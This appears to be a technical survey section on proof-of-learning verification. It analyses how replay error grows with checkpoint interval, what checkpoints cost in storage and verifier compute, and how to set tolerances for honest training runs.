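*ZOCheck* (2026) does vary the number of replayed steps, but its purpose is to describe a way to recover from crashes while fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further). The fine-tuning is zeroth-order, meaning it uses loss values to estimate how to change the weights, without a backward pass to compute the gradient.

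Each of these training steps needs only a small log entry. After a crash, the system can load the initial model and replay the logged steps in order. It can also save occasional full checkpoints, which limit how many steps it has to replay, as a shorter checkpoint interval does in proof-of-learning.

*ZOCheck* plots the error in a language model's weights for a method it calls shortcut replay, using 16-bit floating point. The error increases with the number of replayed steps, so the method doesn't recover the weights that training produced. The text gives no values for the curve.

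The shortcut replay result is weak evidence about proof-of-learning, however, because a proof-of-learning verifier repeats the full training computation, including the backward pass. The error in shortcut replay may come from the shortcut itself as well as from hardware noise, and zeroth-order updates may respond to rounding differently from ordinary gradient updates. The result supports keeping replays short in that recovery system, but it doesn't establish what tolerance a proof-of-learning verifier should use after 100 or 1,000 steps.

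### Gaps in the measurements

The three sets of measurements cover different parts of the problem:

| Work | Model | Training method | Replay length | Exact errors in print |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 | Gradient descent with momentum | 1 to 78,000 steps | At 1 and 78,000 steps |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2 | Optimiser not named in the training details | 1,000 steps | None |
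| *ZOCheck* | Language model | Zeroth-order fine-tuning | Varies | None |

None of these works gives exact errors at several replay lengths for a transformer trained with gradients, though such measurements may exist elsewhere. The ResNet numbers can't be used in their place, so a tolerance for a transformer has to come from replays of that transformer at the chosen interval.

Jia and colleagues also do not report the reproduction error for Adam, although their script uses it for datasets other than MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This widely used optimiser adjusts the size of each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients, which could change how noise affects a replay. When a weight's gradients are all very small, Adam divides by a correspondingly small number, which can turn a slight difference in the gradient into a noticeable difference in the step.

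Low-precision training also needs its own measurements, because the statement by Jia and colleagues that 16-bit storage adds minimal error doesn't apply to 16-bit training. Saving a checkpoint in 16 bits rounds the weights once every k steps, while training in 16 bits can introduce larger rounding errors throughout every step.

These works also don't report how the error grows for different pairs of GPU types. The tables by Jia and colleagues don't separate same-GPU replays from cross-GPU ones. A verifier who measures honest error on one type of GPU could set the tolerance too low and reject an honest prover who trained on another.

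## Why the error grows with the number of steps

Jia and colleagues explain the growth of the reproduction error with a theorem about entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is. According to the theorem, noise gives a long training run an enormous number of possible paths, but it doesn't determine how far apart two paths end, which is what a verifier measures. That distance depends on how the difference between the prover's and the verifier's weights changes from one step to the next. The difference can stay small, grow slowly or grow very quickly, depending on the shape of the loss around the weights.

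### The entropy argument

The argument starts by adding a noise term to the ordinary training step:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient + z(t)

Here η is the learning rate and z(t) is the noise that the hardware and its software libraries introduce at step t. Jia and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across steps and follows the same distribution at every step.

Jia and colleagues then treat training as a Markov process, in which the next state depends on the current state but not on how training reached it. A verifier relies on this property when it starts a replay from a checkpoint and ignores everything before it. The state must include everything that affects the next step. Their state combines the weights with the training settings, and a run with momentum also needs the optimiser state.

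They also call the process stationary, meaning that the chance of moving from one given state to another is the same at every step. This property is usually called time-homogeneity. In a stationary process, the states have the same distribution at every step, which can't be true of training because it begins with random weights and ends with trained ones. Training is time-homogeneous only if the state includes the position in the batch order, because different batches change the same weights differently.

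The theorem holds without stationarity. Given the current state, the only uncertainty about the next one comes from the noise, z(t). Each step therefore adds the entropy of z(t) to the entropy of the path, which is the full sequence of weights. If the noise has the same distribution at every step, each step adds the same amount, so the entropy of the path grows linearly with the number of steps.

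Suppose the noise at each step were a coin flip that moved one weight up or down by a fixed amount. One flip has one bit of entropy, and 100 flips have 100 bits. The number of possible paths doubles with each flip, so after 100 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Jia and colleagues conclude that reproducing a long run exactly is practically impossible, even with the same starting weights and batches, and that a verifier should check the run in short pieces. In their summary of the protocol, they describe step-by-step replay as a way to bound the entropy.

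### Noise that changes during training

The distribution of the noise probably changes during a run. Gradient noise has less effect when the learning rate falls, and rounding errors change as training changes the size of the weights and gradients. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart near 1, but only about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart near 0.01.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which shares most of its authors with the original paper, drops the assumption of identical noise and lets the acceptable error at each step depend on the weights and settings. It adds that the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software, and that nobody has a precise model of how this noise affects training.

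These objections only partly undermine the theorem. If the noise varies, the steps add unequal amounts of entropy, so the total still rises with the number of steps, but not linearly.

A bigger problem is that entropy can't explain the error in replays on different hardware. Suppose the prover and the verifier use different types of GPU, each fully deterministic. Neither run has any randomness once the starting weights and batches are fixed, so the entropy of each path is zero. But the two GPUs round differently, so the replay still misses the checkpoint, and the error can still grow.

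### Path entropy and distance

Even when the noise is random, its entropy doesn't determine the distance between two runs, because entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on their sizes. A coin flip that moves a weight by 0.001 and one that moves it by 1 both have one bit of entropy, but the second causes errors 1,000 times as large.

The distance also depends on how later training steps change earlier errors. Three made-up processes illustrate this. At every step, each adds +1 or −1 at random to the error in a single weight. Before adding the new error, the first process halves the existing error, the second keeps it and the third doubles it. The typical error here is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error.

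| What happens to the old error | Path entropy after 100 steps | Typical error after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | 100 bits | 1.2 |
| Stays the same | 100 bits | 10 |
| Doubles | 100 bits | 7 × 10²⁹ |

The entropy of the path can also grow past the maximum possible for its endpoint. The 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 take up 8.64 million bits in 32-bit format, so the final weights can't have more than 8.64 million bits of entropy. If noise randomised one bit of every weight at each step, the entropy of the path would reach that limit after 32 steps and keep rising.

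Jia and colleagues attribute the large error of a whole-run replay to the linear increase in entropy. The theorem alone can't support that explanation, because entropy can increase linearly while the error hardly grows.

### How training carries an error forward

In a replay, the prover and the verifier take the same training step from slightly different weights. Write g for the gradient on the recorded batch, and p(t) and v(t) for the noise on the two machines:

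prover: W(t+1) = W(t) − η g(W(t)) + p(t)

verifier: W′(t+1) = W′(t) − η g(W′(t)) + v(t)

Let e(t) be the difference between their weights, W′(t) − W(t). Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

e(t+1) = e(t) − η [g(W′(t)) − g(W(t))] + z(t)

Here z(t) is the difference between the two machines' noise, v(t) − p(t), rather than the noise of a single run. The gradients in the brackets differ because the weights differ. While the error is small, the difference between them is roughly H e(t), where H is the curvature matrix, also called the Hessian. Each entry of H gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight increases. This leads to the error recursion:

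e(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) e(t) + z(t)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves e(t) unchanged. The new error is the old error, adjusted for curvature, plus the latest noise. The error is zero when the verifier loads an exact checkpoint. The reproduction error of the segment is the ℓ2 length of e after k steps. Kwok and colleagues derive the same factor, I − ηH, for a network that receives one small disturbance and then trains without further noise.

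The curvature of the loss can shrink or enlarge an error. In a valley, the slope pushes weights on either side towards the bottom, so two nearby runs draw together, whereas on a ridge it pushes them apart. A very steep valley also separates them, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the opposite side.

Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the existing error by a = 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1:

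| Curvature h | Shape of the loss | Multiplier a | Effect of one step on the old error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Gentle valley | 0.95 | Shrinks by 5% |
| 0 | No curvature | 1 | Stays the same |
| −0.5 | Ridge | 1.05 | Grows by 5% |
| 30 | Steep valley | −2 | Doubles and changes sign |

Momentum changes these numbers because the optimiser state also carries an error from step to step, but the same kinds of behaviour remain possible.

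### Bounded, square-root and exponential growth

The simplest case has one weight, a constant multiplier a, and independent noise that averages zero and has a typical size of σ. The noise from the latest step counts in full. The noise from the step before has gone through one multiplication by a, the noise before that through two, and so on. After k steps:

typical error = σ √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(k−1)))

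For the three multipliers closest to 1, the formula gives:

| Steps replayed (k) | a = 0.95 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1σ | 1σ | 1σ |
| 10 | 2.6σ | 3.2σ | 4.0σ |
| 100 | 3.2σ | 10σ | 411σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 32σ | 5 × 10²¹σ |

At a = 0.95, the error levels off because training soon removes old errors as fast as noise adds new ones. At a = 1, individual errors keep their size but partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of k. At a = 1.05, the total grows exponentially, and the earliest errors eventually contribute the most to it. The three cases still look similar after ten steps, so the error in a short replay doesn't reliably predict the error in a long one.

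The table assumes that the noise has no preferred direction, but a consistent difference in rounding between two types of GPU might push the weights the same way at every step. With a = 1, the error would then grow in proportion to k, so 100 pushes would give 100 times the error of one push instead of 10 times.

A real network has many directions, each with its own multiplier, and both the directions and the multipliers change during training. A few directions with multipliers above 1 can account for most of the error. Suppose ResNet-20 had a multiplier of 1.05 in one direction and 0.95 in the other 269,999, with equal noise in all of them. After about 130 steps, that one direction would contribute more to the ℓ2 error than all the others combined.

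The recursion could also explain the sharp rise in error that Jia and colleagues found at a learning rate of 1 in 12-step replays. If we ignore momentum and assume a curvature of 3, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 0.7 and a typical error of 1.4σ after 12 steps. A learning rate of 1 gives a multiplier of −2 and a typical error of about 2,365σ. At low learning rates, most multipliers are close to 1, so they have little effect on the error over 12 steps.

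### Why growth levels off

Exponential growth can't continue for thousands of steps. The recursion approximates the gradient at the verifier's weights from the curvature near the prover's weights, which works only while the two sets of weights are close. Once they are far apart, a larger error no longer produces a proportionally larger difference between the gradients.

The size of the weights sets a rough ceiling on the error. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* reports an ℓ2 norm of 55.5 for the weights of a trained ResNet-20. Two weight vectors with that norm at right angles to each other are 78.5 apart. The reference distance of 71.4 is slightly less because the angle between the weight vectors of independently trained networks is a little under 90 degrees.

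The prover and the verifier start each segment from the same weights, so the error can't exceed the sum of the distances they move. In a short segment they move less, so this limit is lower. If each moves by 2, they end at most 4 apart, which is only 0.06 of the reference distance, even if their updates have nothing in common.

Kwok and colleagues found evidence that the distance between training runs also levels off in a larger network. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, made two copies and trained both on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, with the same batches and deterministic computation. The only difference was a single disturbance to one copy near the start. The copies finished 39.4 apart in ℓ2 distance when the disturbance was 0.001% of the size of the network's initial weights, and 40.4 apart when it was 1,000 times larger.

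Without new noise, the recursion would make the final distance 1,000 times larger as well. The distance must therefore have grown beyond the range where the recursion applies. Even so, the loss barrier between the copies was zero to two decimal places, so training can be stable by that measure while the weights move far apart.

### What the measured endpoints can show

ResNet-20's error is 0.001 after one step and 0.955 over the whole run. Starting from the one-step error, square-root growth would give 0.28 by the end of the run, and proportional growth would give 78. Bounded growth would give less than 0.28. Taken at face value, the one-step and whole-run errors mean that training amplified the errors at some stage or that the noise had a consistent direction.

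The one-step value is too coarse for a firm conclusion. Square-root growth would reach 0.955 if each step contributed an error of 0.0034. That is more than three times the printed value of 0.001, but it is still very small, and the printed value has only one significant digit and a spread of 0.001. On the other hand, the prediction of 0.28 may be too high if part of the 0.001 comes from saving the weights in 16-bit format, because that rounding doesn't happen at every step.

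If the error levels off, it is even harder to infer how fast it grew from its starting and final values. A constant multiplier of about 1.000088 per step would take the error from 0.001 to 0.955 over 78,000 steps. A multiplier of 1.05 would do the same in about 141 steps, and the error could then stay at that ceiling for the rest of the run. A checkpoint every 390 steps would work well in the first case but badly in the second, even though the starting and final errors are the same.

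Jia and colleagues report a lower error for one checkpoint per epoch, but this isn't conclusive because the maximum possible error is also lower over a single epoch. Especially in the early epochs, two runs could end up as far apart as their movement allows and still have a small normalised error.

A more direct test would run several replays from the same checkpoint, each twice as long as the one before. If growth is bounded, doubling the length eventually leaves the error about the same. Doubling multiplies the error by about 1.4 under square-root growth and by 2 if the noise pushes steadily in one direction. Under exponential growth, the factor rises with each doubling. The replays would have to be short enough to keep the error well below the ceiling, and the test would have to be repeated at different stages of training.

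### Early and late in a run

Kwok and colleagues tested how sensitivity changes during training by disturbing one of two identical ResNet-20 networks at different times in 25,000-step runs on CIFAR-10. Both copies used the same batches, random choices and deterministic computation, and they stayed exactly identical without a disturbance. Any later difference therefore came from how training carried the disturbance forward.

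At the start of training, changing a single weight by less than the usual hardware noise produced a loss barrier between the final networks. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after 0.5% of the run, or about 125 steps. Halfway through, only disturbances as large as 10% of the initial weights produced a barrier. Real replays receive new noise at every step, so they should be at least as unstable as these runs, which were disturbed only once.

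The learning rate probably affects how the error grows. Kwok and colleagues normally raised it gradually over the first 2% of training. Extending this warm-up to 20% made training more stable, which fits the recursion because a lower rate brings the multipliers closer to 1. A wider and shallower network also helped, while the Adam optimiser made training less stable. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

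These results make exponential growth likely in the first steps, but Kwok and colleagues found that ℓ2 distance didn't grow exponentially over the whole of training. Its curve was also nearly the same for every size of disturbance. They leave the mechanism open. One possibility is that the distance grows exponentially at first but soon reaches the local ceiling. After that, it would depend on how far the two networks travel and no longer on the size of the original disturbance.

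Square-root growth is more likely late in a run, when the learning rate is low. With a curvature of −0.5, the multiplier is 1.05 at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 1.0005 at a rate of 0.001. Over an epoch of 390 steps, the lower rate gives a typical error of 22σ, close to the 20σ of pure square-root growth. At the higher rate, the formula gives 6 × 10⁸σ, so the error would reach the ceiling long before the epoch ended.

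The smaller loss barriers later in training are weaker evidence that the weights separate slowly. In the ResNet-50 experiment, copies disturbed a tenth of the way through fine-tuning still finished about 38 apart, even though there was no measurable barrier between them. However, fine-tuning starts a new task, so those copies may have separated more than they would have in the last epochs of an ordinary run.

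Language models may not follow the same pattern of becoming less sensitive with more training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at different stages of its pre-training, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks.

For image classifiers like ResNet-20, the error probably grows exponentially early in training and with the square root of the number of steps later, so equal checkpoint intervals can produce very different errors. Checkpoints may need to be closer together in the first epochs than near the end, and the errors measured in honest replays of late segments alone could be much smaller than those to expect in early ones.

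## What the interval costs in storage and verifier compute

Closely spaced checkpoints keep replays short and honest errors small, but they take up a lot of space.

### The two formulas

Suppose a run has E epochs of S steps each, and the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. Jia and colleagues give the size of the record as:

storage = (E · S / k) × size of one checkpoint

E · S is the total number of steps, so doubling the interval halves the storage. If the verifier replays Q segments in each epoch, and each segment has k steps, then:

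replay work = E · Q · k steps

Dividing this by the E · S steps of the whole run gives Q · k / S, the share of training that the verifier repeats.

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. At 32 bits (four bytes) each, one copy takes up 1.08 MB. Here is the arithmetic for the 78,000-step run, counting only the weights:

| Interval k | Checkpoints | Storage | Share replayed, Q = 1 | Share replayed, Q = 5 |
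| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7.0 GB | 3.1% | 15% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% | 50% |
| 390 | 200 | 216 MB | 100% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues take one checkpoint per epoch as the baseline and define storage overhead as S/k, which is 32.5 at k = 12 and 390 at k = 1. With only the baseline checkpoints, each epoch is a single segment, so a verifier who follows their rule of checking every epoch has to repeat all of training. The verifier can then save computation only by skipping some epochs entirely. Under the default settings in the released scripts, k = 100 and Q = 2, the verifier repeats about half of training.

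### A fixed number of segments or a fixed share of steps

Longer intervals make verification more expensive only if the verifier keeps checking the same number of segments. Suppose a run has T steps, and the verifier picks n segments at random. The run has T/k segments, so the chance of picking one particular altered segment is:

n ÷ (T/k) = n · k / T

This is also the share of training steps that the verifier replays. If n is fixed, the work and the chance of detection both rise with k. If the verifier instead fixes the share of steps, it replays fewer segments as k grows, and the work and the chance of detection stay the same.

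For the ResNet-20 run with one altered segment, the arithmetic gives:

| Interval k | Steps replayed, 200 segments | Chance of a hit | Segments replayed, 10% of steps | Chance of a hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 0.26% | 7,800 | 10% |
| 12 | 2,400 | 3.1% | 650 | 10% |
| 390 | 78,000 | 100% | 20 | 10% |

If the verifier replays a fixed share of training, a longer checkpoint interval reduces storage and leaves the replay work unchanged. Storage and compute alone therefore favour the longest possible interval, but reproduction error limits it because a longer replay may need a wider tolerance.

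The interval also affects detection when a forger alters several steps in a row. Suppose the forger alters 20 consecutive steps, the verifier replays 10% of the run, and any altered segment fails its replay. At k = 1, the altered steps fill 20 segments, and the verifier has an 88% chance of picking at least one. At k = 12, they fit into two or three segments, which lowers the chance to 19% or 27%. At k = 390, they usually fit into one, and the chance is 10%.

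If the forger spreads the 20 steps over 20 different segments, the chance of detection is about 88% at all three intervals. A forger who knows the interval would therefore pack the false steps into as few segments as possible. Short segments give more protection against such a forger for the same replay work.

These figures assume random checks. Checking the largest updates first works better when the forgery leaves an unusually large jump.

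### Sampling individual steps

A verifier can also sample individual steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this for outsourced fine-tuning of language models. To check a step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and replays every step up to and including the chosen one. If all steps are equally likely to be chosen, the auditor replays (k + 1)/2 steps on average.

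A small sample can therefore require a lot of replay. In a 200-step run with k = 20, a sample of ten steps is 5% of the run. Replaying from the preceding checkpoint to each sampled step separately would take about 105 steps on average, or just over half the run.

Xia and colleagues calculate the chance that ten steps picked at random from 200 include at least one bad step. That chance is 5% with one bad step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. The chance of rejecting the record can be higher, because each replay also covers the steps before the chosen one and can fail on any of them.

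To use a smaller sample, ReplayAudit ranks steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and weight updates are, then draws part of the sample from the top of the ranking. In tests on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update.

They then timed complete audits of an honest run on a smaller model, using sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step. For two kinds of learning-rate change, the audits took 49% and 67% less time than with uniform sampling. For five skipped updates, none of which ranked near the top, the audit took 38% longer.

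The researchers chose these sample sizes using the known positions of the altered steps. A real auditor doesn't know those positions, so the savings depend on correctly guessing what kind of change a dishonest prover would make.

Their model of the verifier's work also includes a fixed overhead for each check, because the verifier has to load a checkpoint before replaying anything. If the verifier replays a fixed share of the run, the total overhead grows as the interval shrinks. Replaying 10% of the ResNet-20 run requires 7,800 replays at k = 1 and 20 at k = 390.

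### What a checkpoint has to hold

The storage formula counts only the weights, but the code from Jia and colleagues also saves the optimiser state in each checkpoint. Momentum adds one number per weight, which doubles a ResNet-20 checkpoint to about 2.2 MB and the record at k = 1 from 84 GB to 168 GB. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, so it would triple the weights-only record to about 253 GB.

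Leaving the optimiser state out of a checkpoint saves space but makes the first steps of the replay inaccurate. Suppose the gradient stays constant and momentum keeps 90% of the accumulated gradient at each step, as in the released code. By the time the prover saves the checkpoint, each step moves the weights by ten times the product of the learning rate and the gradient. A verifier who starts with zero momentum moves them by only 1 times that product in the first step, 1.9 times in the second and 2.7 times in the third.

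| Interval k | Prover's movement | Replay's movement | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 120 | 55 | 54% |
| 390 | 3,900 | 3,810 | 2.3% |

Missing momentum therefore causes the largest relative error at short intervals, where storing it also takes the most space. In this example, the shortfall levels off at 90 units over long intervals. In real training, the gradients change, and later steps can magnify the early error.

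Xia and colleagues list what else a checkpoint needs, including the position in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. These take up very little space compared with the weights.

The 2021 code's data loader randomly crops and flips the CIFAR images and also rotates those in CIFAR-100, but the code does not save the state of the random number generators. A replay therefore trains on differently altered copies of the images. Saving the generators' state would remove this difference and add a few kilobytes to each checkpoint.

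### Saving in 16 bits

Saving the weights in 16-bit format halves their size, so the ResNet-20 record at k = 1 shrinks from 84 GB to 42 GB, but the replay then starts from rounded weights instead of the ones the prover used. For ResNet-20, the rounding error is at most about 0.027 in ℓ2 distance and typically about 0.01.

Training then carries the starting error forward like any other error. In a direction where each step multiplies the error by 1.05, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 in 12 steps and 131 in 100 steps. Jia and colleagues' claim that 16-bit saving adds minimal error may therefore hold only for short replays of a network.

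A prover could avoid the starting error by copying the rounded weights back into the network and continuing to train from them. The checkpoint would then hold exactly the weights that the next step used, but the rounding would slightly change the training.

The released code doesn't get the space savings of 16-bit saving, because its training script writes 32-bit files. The verification functions have an option to round the weights after loading them and again before measuring the distance, which reproduces the effect of 16-bit saving on the error.

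Rounding Adam's optimiser state is riskier. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a weight's average squared gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so with a steady gradient and the common setting of keeping 99.9% of the average at each step, the first replayed step for that weight would be about 30 times too large.

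### Data and transfers

The prover's log also includes the order of the training examples. For the ResNet-20 run, this is a list of about 10 million example indices, which takes up 80 MB at eight bytes per index. The size of the list doesn't depend on k. With one checkpoint per epoch, the list is more than a third the size of the saved weights.

A prover who keeps the data private until the verifier asks for them must also store a copy of the dataset, which is about 154 MB for CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the share of the examples that the verifier can expect to need:

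share of examples = 1 − (1 − Q · k / S)^E

For the ResNet-20 run, the verifier needs 40% of the training examples to replay one single-step segment per epoch. Replaying five per epoch checks only 1.3% of the training steps but requires 92% of the examples, so verification can reveal nearly all of a private dataset. At k = 12 and Q = 5, the verifier needs practically all the examples. The share is high because every epoch goes through the dataset in a new order, so even a few batches from each of the 200 epochs cover most of it.

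The replay formula also leaves out the work of finding the largest updates. The verification script released by Jia and colleagues loads every checkpoint to measure the distances between them. At k = 1 and Q = 1, the verifier would read 84 GB of weights, plus the optimiser state saved in the same files, to choose 200 steps to replay. A verifier that chose segments at random would need to load only the checkpoints at the two ends of each segment.

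The prover could report the size of each update instead, as in ReplayAudit. But a dishonest prover can report false sizes, and the verifier can catch them only in the steps it replays.

### Hashes in place of stored weights

A prover can commit to a checkpoint by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Hashes for all 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would take about 2.5 MB, at 32 bytes each. If the prover later provides a checkpoint, the verifier can check that it matches the published hash.

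Sending hashes of the checkpoints reduces the data that the prover has to send, because the verifier needs full weights only for the segments it picks. The prover must still keep each checkpoint or be able to rebuild it exactly, because a replay can't start from a hash. The prover can store fewer checkpoints at once by committing to one epoch at a time, as in *SciCheck*.

ReplayAudit records a hash for every step and saves the full training state only at intervals. The auditor can check the result at a step that has no saved weights, but only if the replay gives exactly the same bits.

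Jia and colleagues also considered fuzzy extractors and locality-sensitive hashing, two ways to make fingerprints that tolerate small differences. They left both for future work because it is hard to find an error bound that suits every choice of E, Q and k.

### Scaling up to a language model

A language model's pretraining may go through its data only about once, so "one checkpoint per epoch" doesn't help much in choosing the interval k. It is more useful to compare k with the total number of training steps, T. The prover stores T/k checkpoints, and each segment the verifier reruns is k/T of the training.

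Take a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights. Its weights take up 32 GB in 32-bit format, and Adam's state brings the checkpoint to 96 GB. Assuming a round million training steps, the arithmetic gives:

| Interval k | Checkpoints | Storage | One segment as a share of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 96 PB | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 960 TB | 0.01% |
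| 1,000 | 1,000 | 96 TB | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.6 TB | 1% |

Saving a checkpoint at every step is impractical. At k = 1,000, replaying ten random segments takes 1% of the training computation and, if only one segment was altered, has a 1% chance of finding it. The verifier needs 128 GB for each segment it replays, which covers the full starting checkpoint and the segment's final weights. Ranking all the updates by size would require 32 TB of weights.

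In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the savings from longer intervals on Qwen3, another open-weight language model. Increasing the interval from 1 to 2,000 steps reduced storage and data transfer by a factor of 1,996, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

Su and colleagues' system compares gradients instead of weights and replays a random sample of segments. At a 2,000-step interval, it added 14.3% to the computation of unverified training, not counting the initial work of measuring differences between GPUs in honest training. They note that a longer interval may also require a looser limit on those differences.

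### Splitting the model as well as the run

Replaying a large language model's training step normally requires the whole model, which is a problem if the verifier has little memory or the owner keeps the weights secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AFTUNE, a system for checking a cloud provider's fine-tuning. The provider runs the checks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The client learns the results without seeing the weights.

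AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. To make each block checkable on its own, the provider records the data that pass between groups of layers at every step. These are the activations (the layers' outputs) in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass. The total storage has two parts:

storage = checkpoints × (weights + optimiser state) + layer boundaries × steps × (activations + gradients)

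Spacing the checkpoints further apart reduces only the first part.

Jin and colleagues measured the costs of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, which takes 128 steps at their batch size of 16:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Added training time | Storage | Time to verify one block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201.0 GB | 21.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
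| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131.3 GB | 76.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |

For Llama-3.1-8B, going from 8 to 16 steps per block reduced storage by only 10%, to 131.3 GB. The 14.9 GB saved is about the size of one 16-bit copy of the model, which suggests that the provider kept one fewer checkpoint. If so, most of the remaining storage must be activations and gradients.

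With LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, saving Llama's checkpoints one eighth as often also reduced storage only slightly, from 117.5 GB to 114.8 GB.

How much storage the optimiser adds also depends on the mix of stored data. The table's figures are for plain gradient descent. Switching Llama to AdamW tripled the size of each checkpoint but increased total storage by only 41%, to 206.6 GB.

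In one of the paper's examples, a client pays for three epochs of training on 100,000 examples. If storage grew in proportion to the length of the job, this longer job would need about 21 TB for Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

Verification is also slow compared with training. Fine-tuning Llama on the 2,048 examples took 62.8 seconds without recording, while verifying one block of four layers and eight steps took 48.2 seconds. The model has 32 main layers, so the run has at least 128 such blocks, and checking them one after another would take at least 1.7 hours. The provider can check several blocks at once and doesn't need GPUs for this step, but most clients would probably check only a sample.

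When the client checks a fixed share of blocks, shorter blocks improve the chance of detection. Jin and colleagues consider a provider who poisons 10% of the training examples and packs them into as few blocks as possible. A client who checks 20% of the blocks at random has a 36% chance of catching this with eight-step blocks and a 59% chance with four-step blocks.

AFTUNE also separates checkpoint spacing from the length of the replay that must pass the error test. By default, it saves a checkpoint once every eight blocks, or every 64 steps for eight-step blocks. To check a block between two checkpoints, the provider first rebuilds its starting state from the last checkpoint, which takes up to 15.1 seconds for Llama. The hash of this state must match the one recorded during training. The trusted environment then replays only the block's eight steps and allows for small numerical differences.

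Numerical error can therefore build up over eight steps instead of 64. Jin and colleagues found that the error in the replayed weights increased with the number of layers and the number of steps in a block, though they show the values only in a plot.

Rebuilding the starting state works only if the provider can reproduce its own training bit for bit. Some layers contain operations that can't be reproduced exactly, as in one of the vision models the team tested. AFTUNE puts those layers in separate blocks and saves their weights at every block boundary, so it loses the storage savings for that part of the model.

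## Setting the tolerance for honest runs

Once the prover has fixed the checkpoint interval k, the verifier has to choose the tolerance, δ, before replaying anything. Jia and colleagues give the condition it must meet:

largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

For ResNet-20 with a checkpoint at every step, the tolerance δ can be anywhere from 0.071 to 71.4 in ℓ2 distance, a thousandfold range. With a smaller δ the verifier would reject honest provers, and with a larger one it would accept a checkpoint from an unrelated network. When the verifier replays the whole run, the range almost disappears.

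The upper limit on δ, d_ref, is very loose. Jia and colleagues also built false records by running training backwards from a finished network, solving at each step for weights that could have preceded it. With a checkpoint at every step, these records had normalised ℓ2 errors of only 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, so a δ just below d_ref would accept both.

They advise calibrating δ before verification starts, because it depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpoint interval and training settings. They also suggest that a law could set acceptable ranges. Because δ depends on so many factors, a law could more easily prescribe how to measure it than what value to use.

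They add that the choice of checkpoint interval k doesn't matter to an honest prover, since the tolerance δ already allows for the noise. That is true only if the verifier raises δ as k increases.

### Two rules of thumb

The proof-of-learning paper suggests setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. In their companion post, Jia and colleagues say that in practice they set it two orders of magnitude below d_ref, which is 0.71 in ℓ2 distance for ResNet-20.

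These rules can give very different answers because updates shrink when the learning rate falls. Suppose ResNet-20's average update has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 at first, and the gradients stay the same size while the learning rate follows the schedule in the released code:

| Epochs | δ from the average update | δ from d_ref |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 101–150 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 151–200 | 0.005 | 0.71 |

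The two values are close in the first half of the run but differ by a factor of more than 100 at the end. The smaller values may be too strict. The largest honest one-step error was about 0.071. If it came from one of the last 100 epochs, a δ based on those epochs' updates would reject an honest prover.

The d_ref rule also does not depend on k. The post gives it for a single-step replay, where it leaves a margin of about ten times the largest honest error for ResNet-20 and five times for ResNet-50. ResNet-20's error would use up that margin after 100 steps if it grew with the square root of k, or after ten if it grew in proportion to k. A prover who saved one checkpoint per epoch would fail in either case.

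Setting the tolerance to one hundredth of the reference value is about ten times looser with cosine similarity than with ℓ2 distance. With ℓ2, the replay can rotate ResNet-20's weight vector by at most about 0.7 degrees. With cosine similarity, the limit is 7.4 degrees, because one minus cosine similarity shrinks with the square of the angle.

### Measuring honest runs

A verifier can set the tolerance from measured errors instead of a rule of thumb by training a model of the same design, replaying its segments and recording the errors. But an honest prover has to pass every check. Jia and colleagues write the chance of accepting an honest record as the product of the chances of accepting each checked segment, so each extra check raises the risk of rejecting an honest prover.

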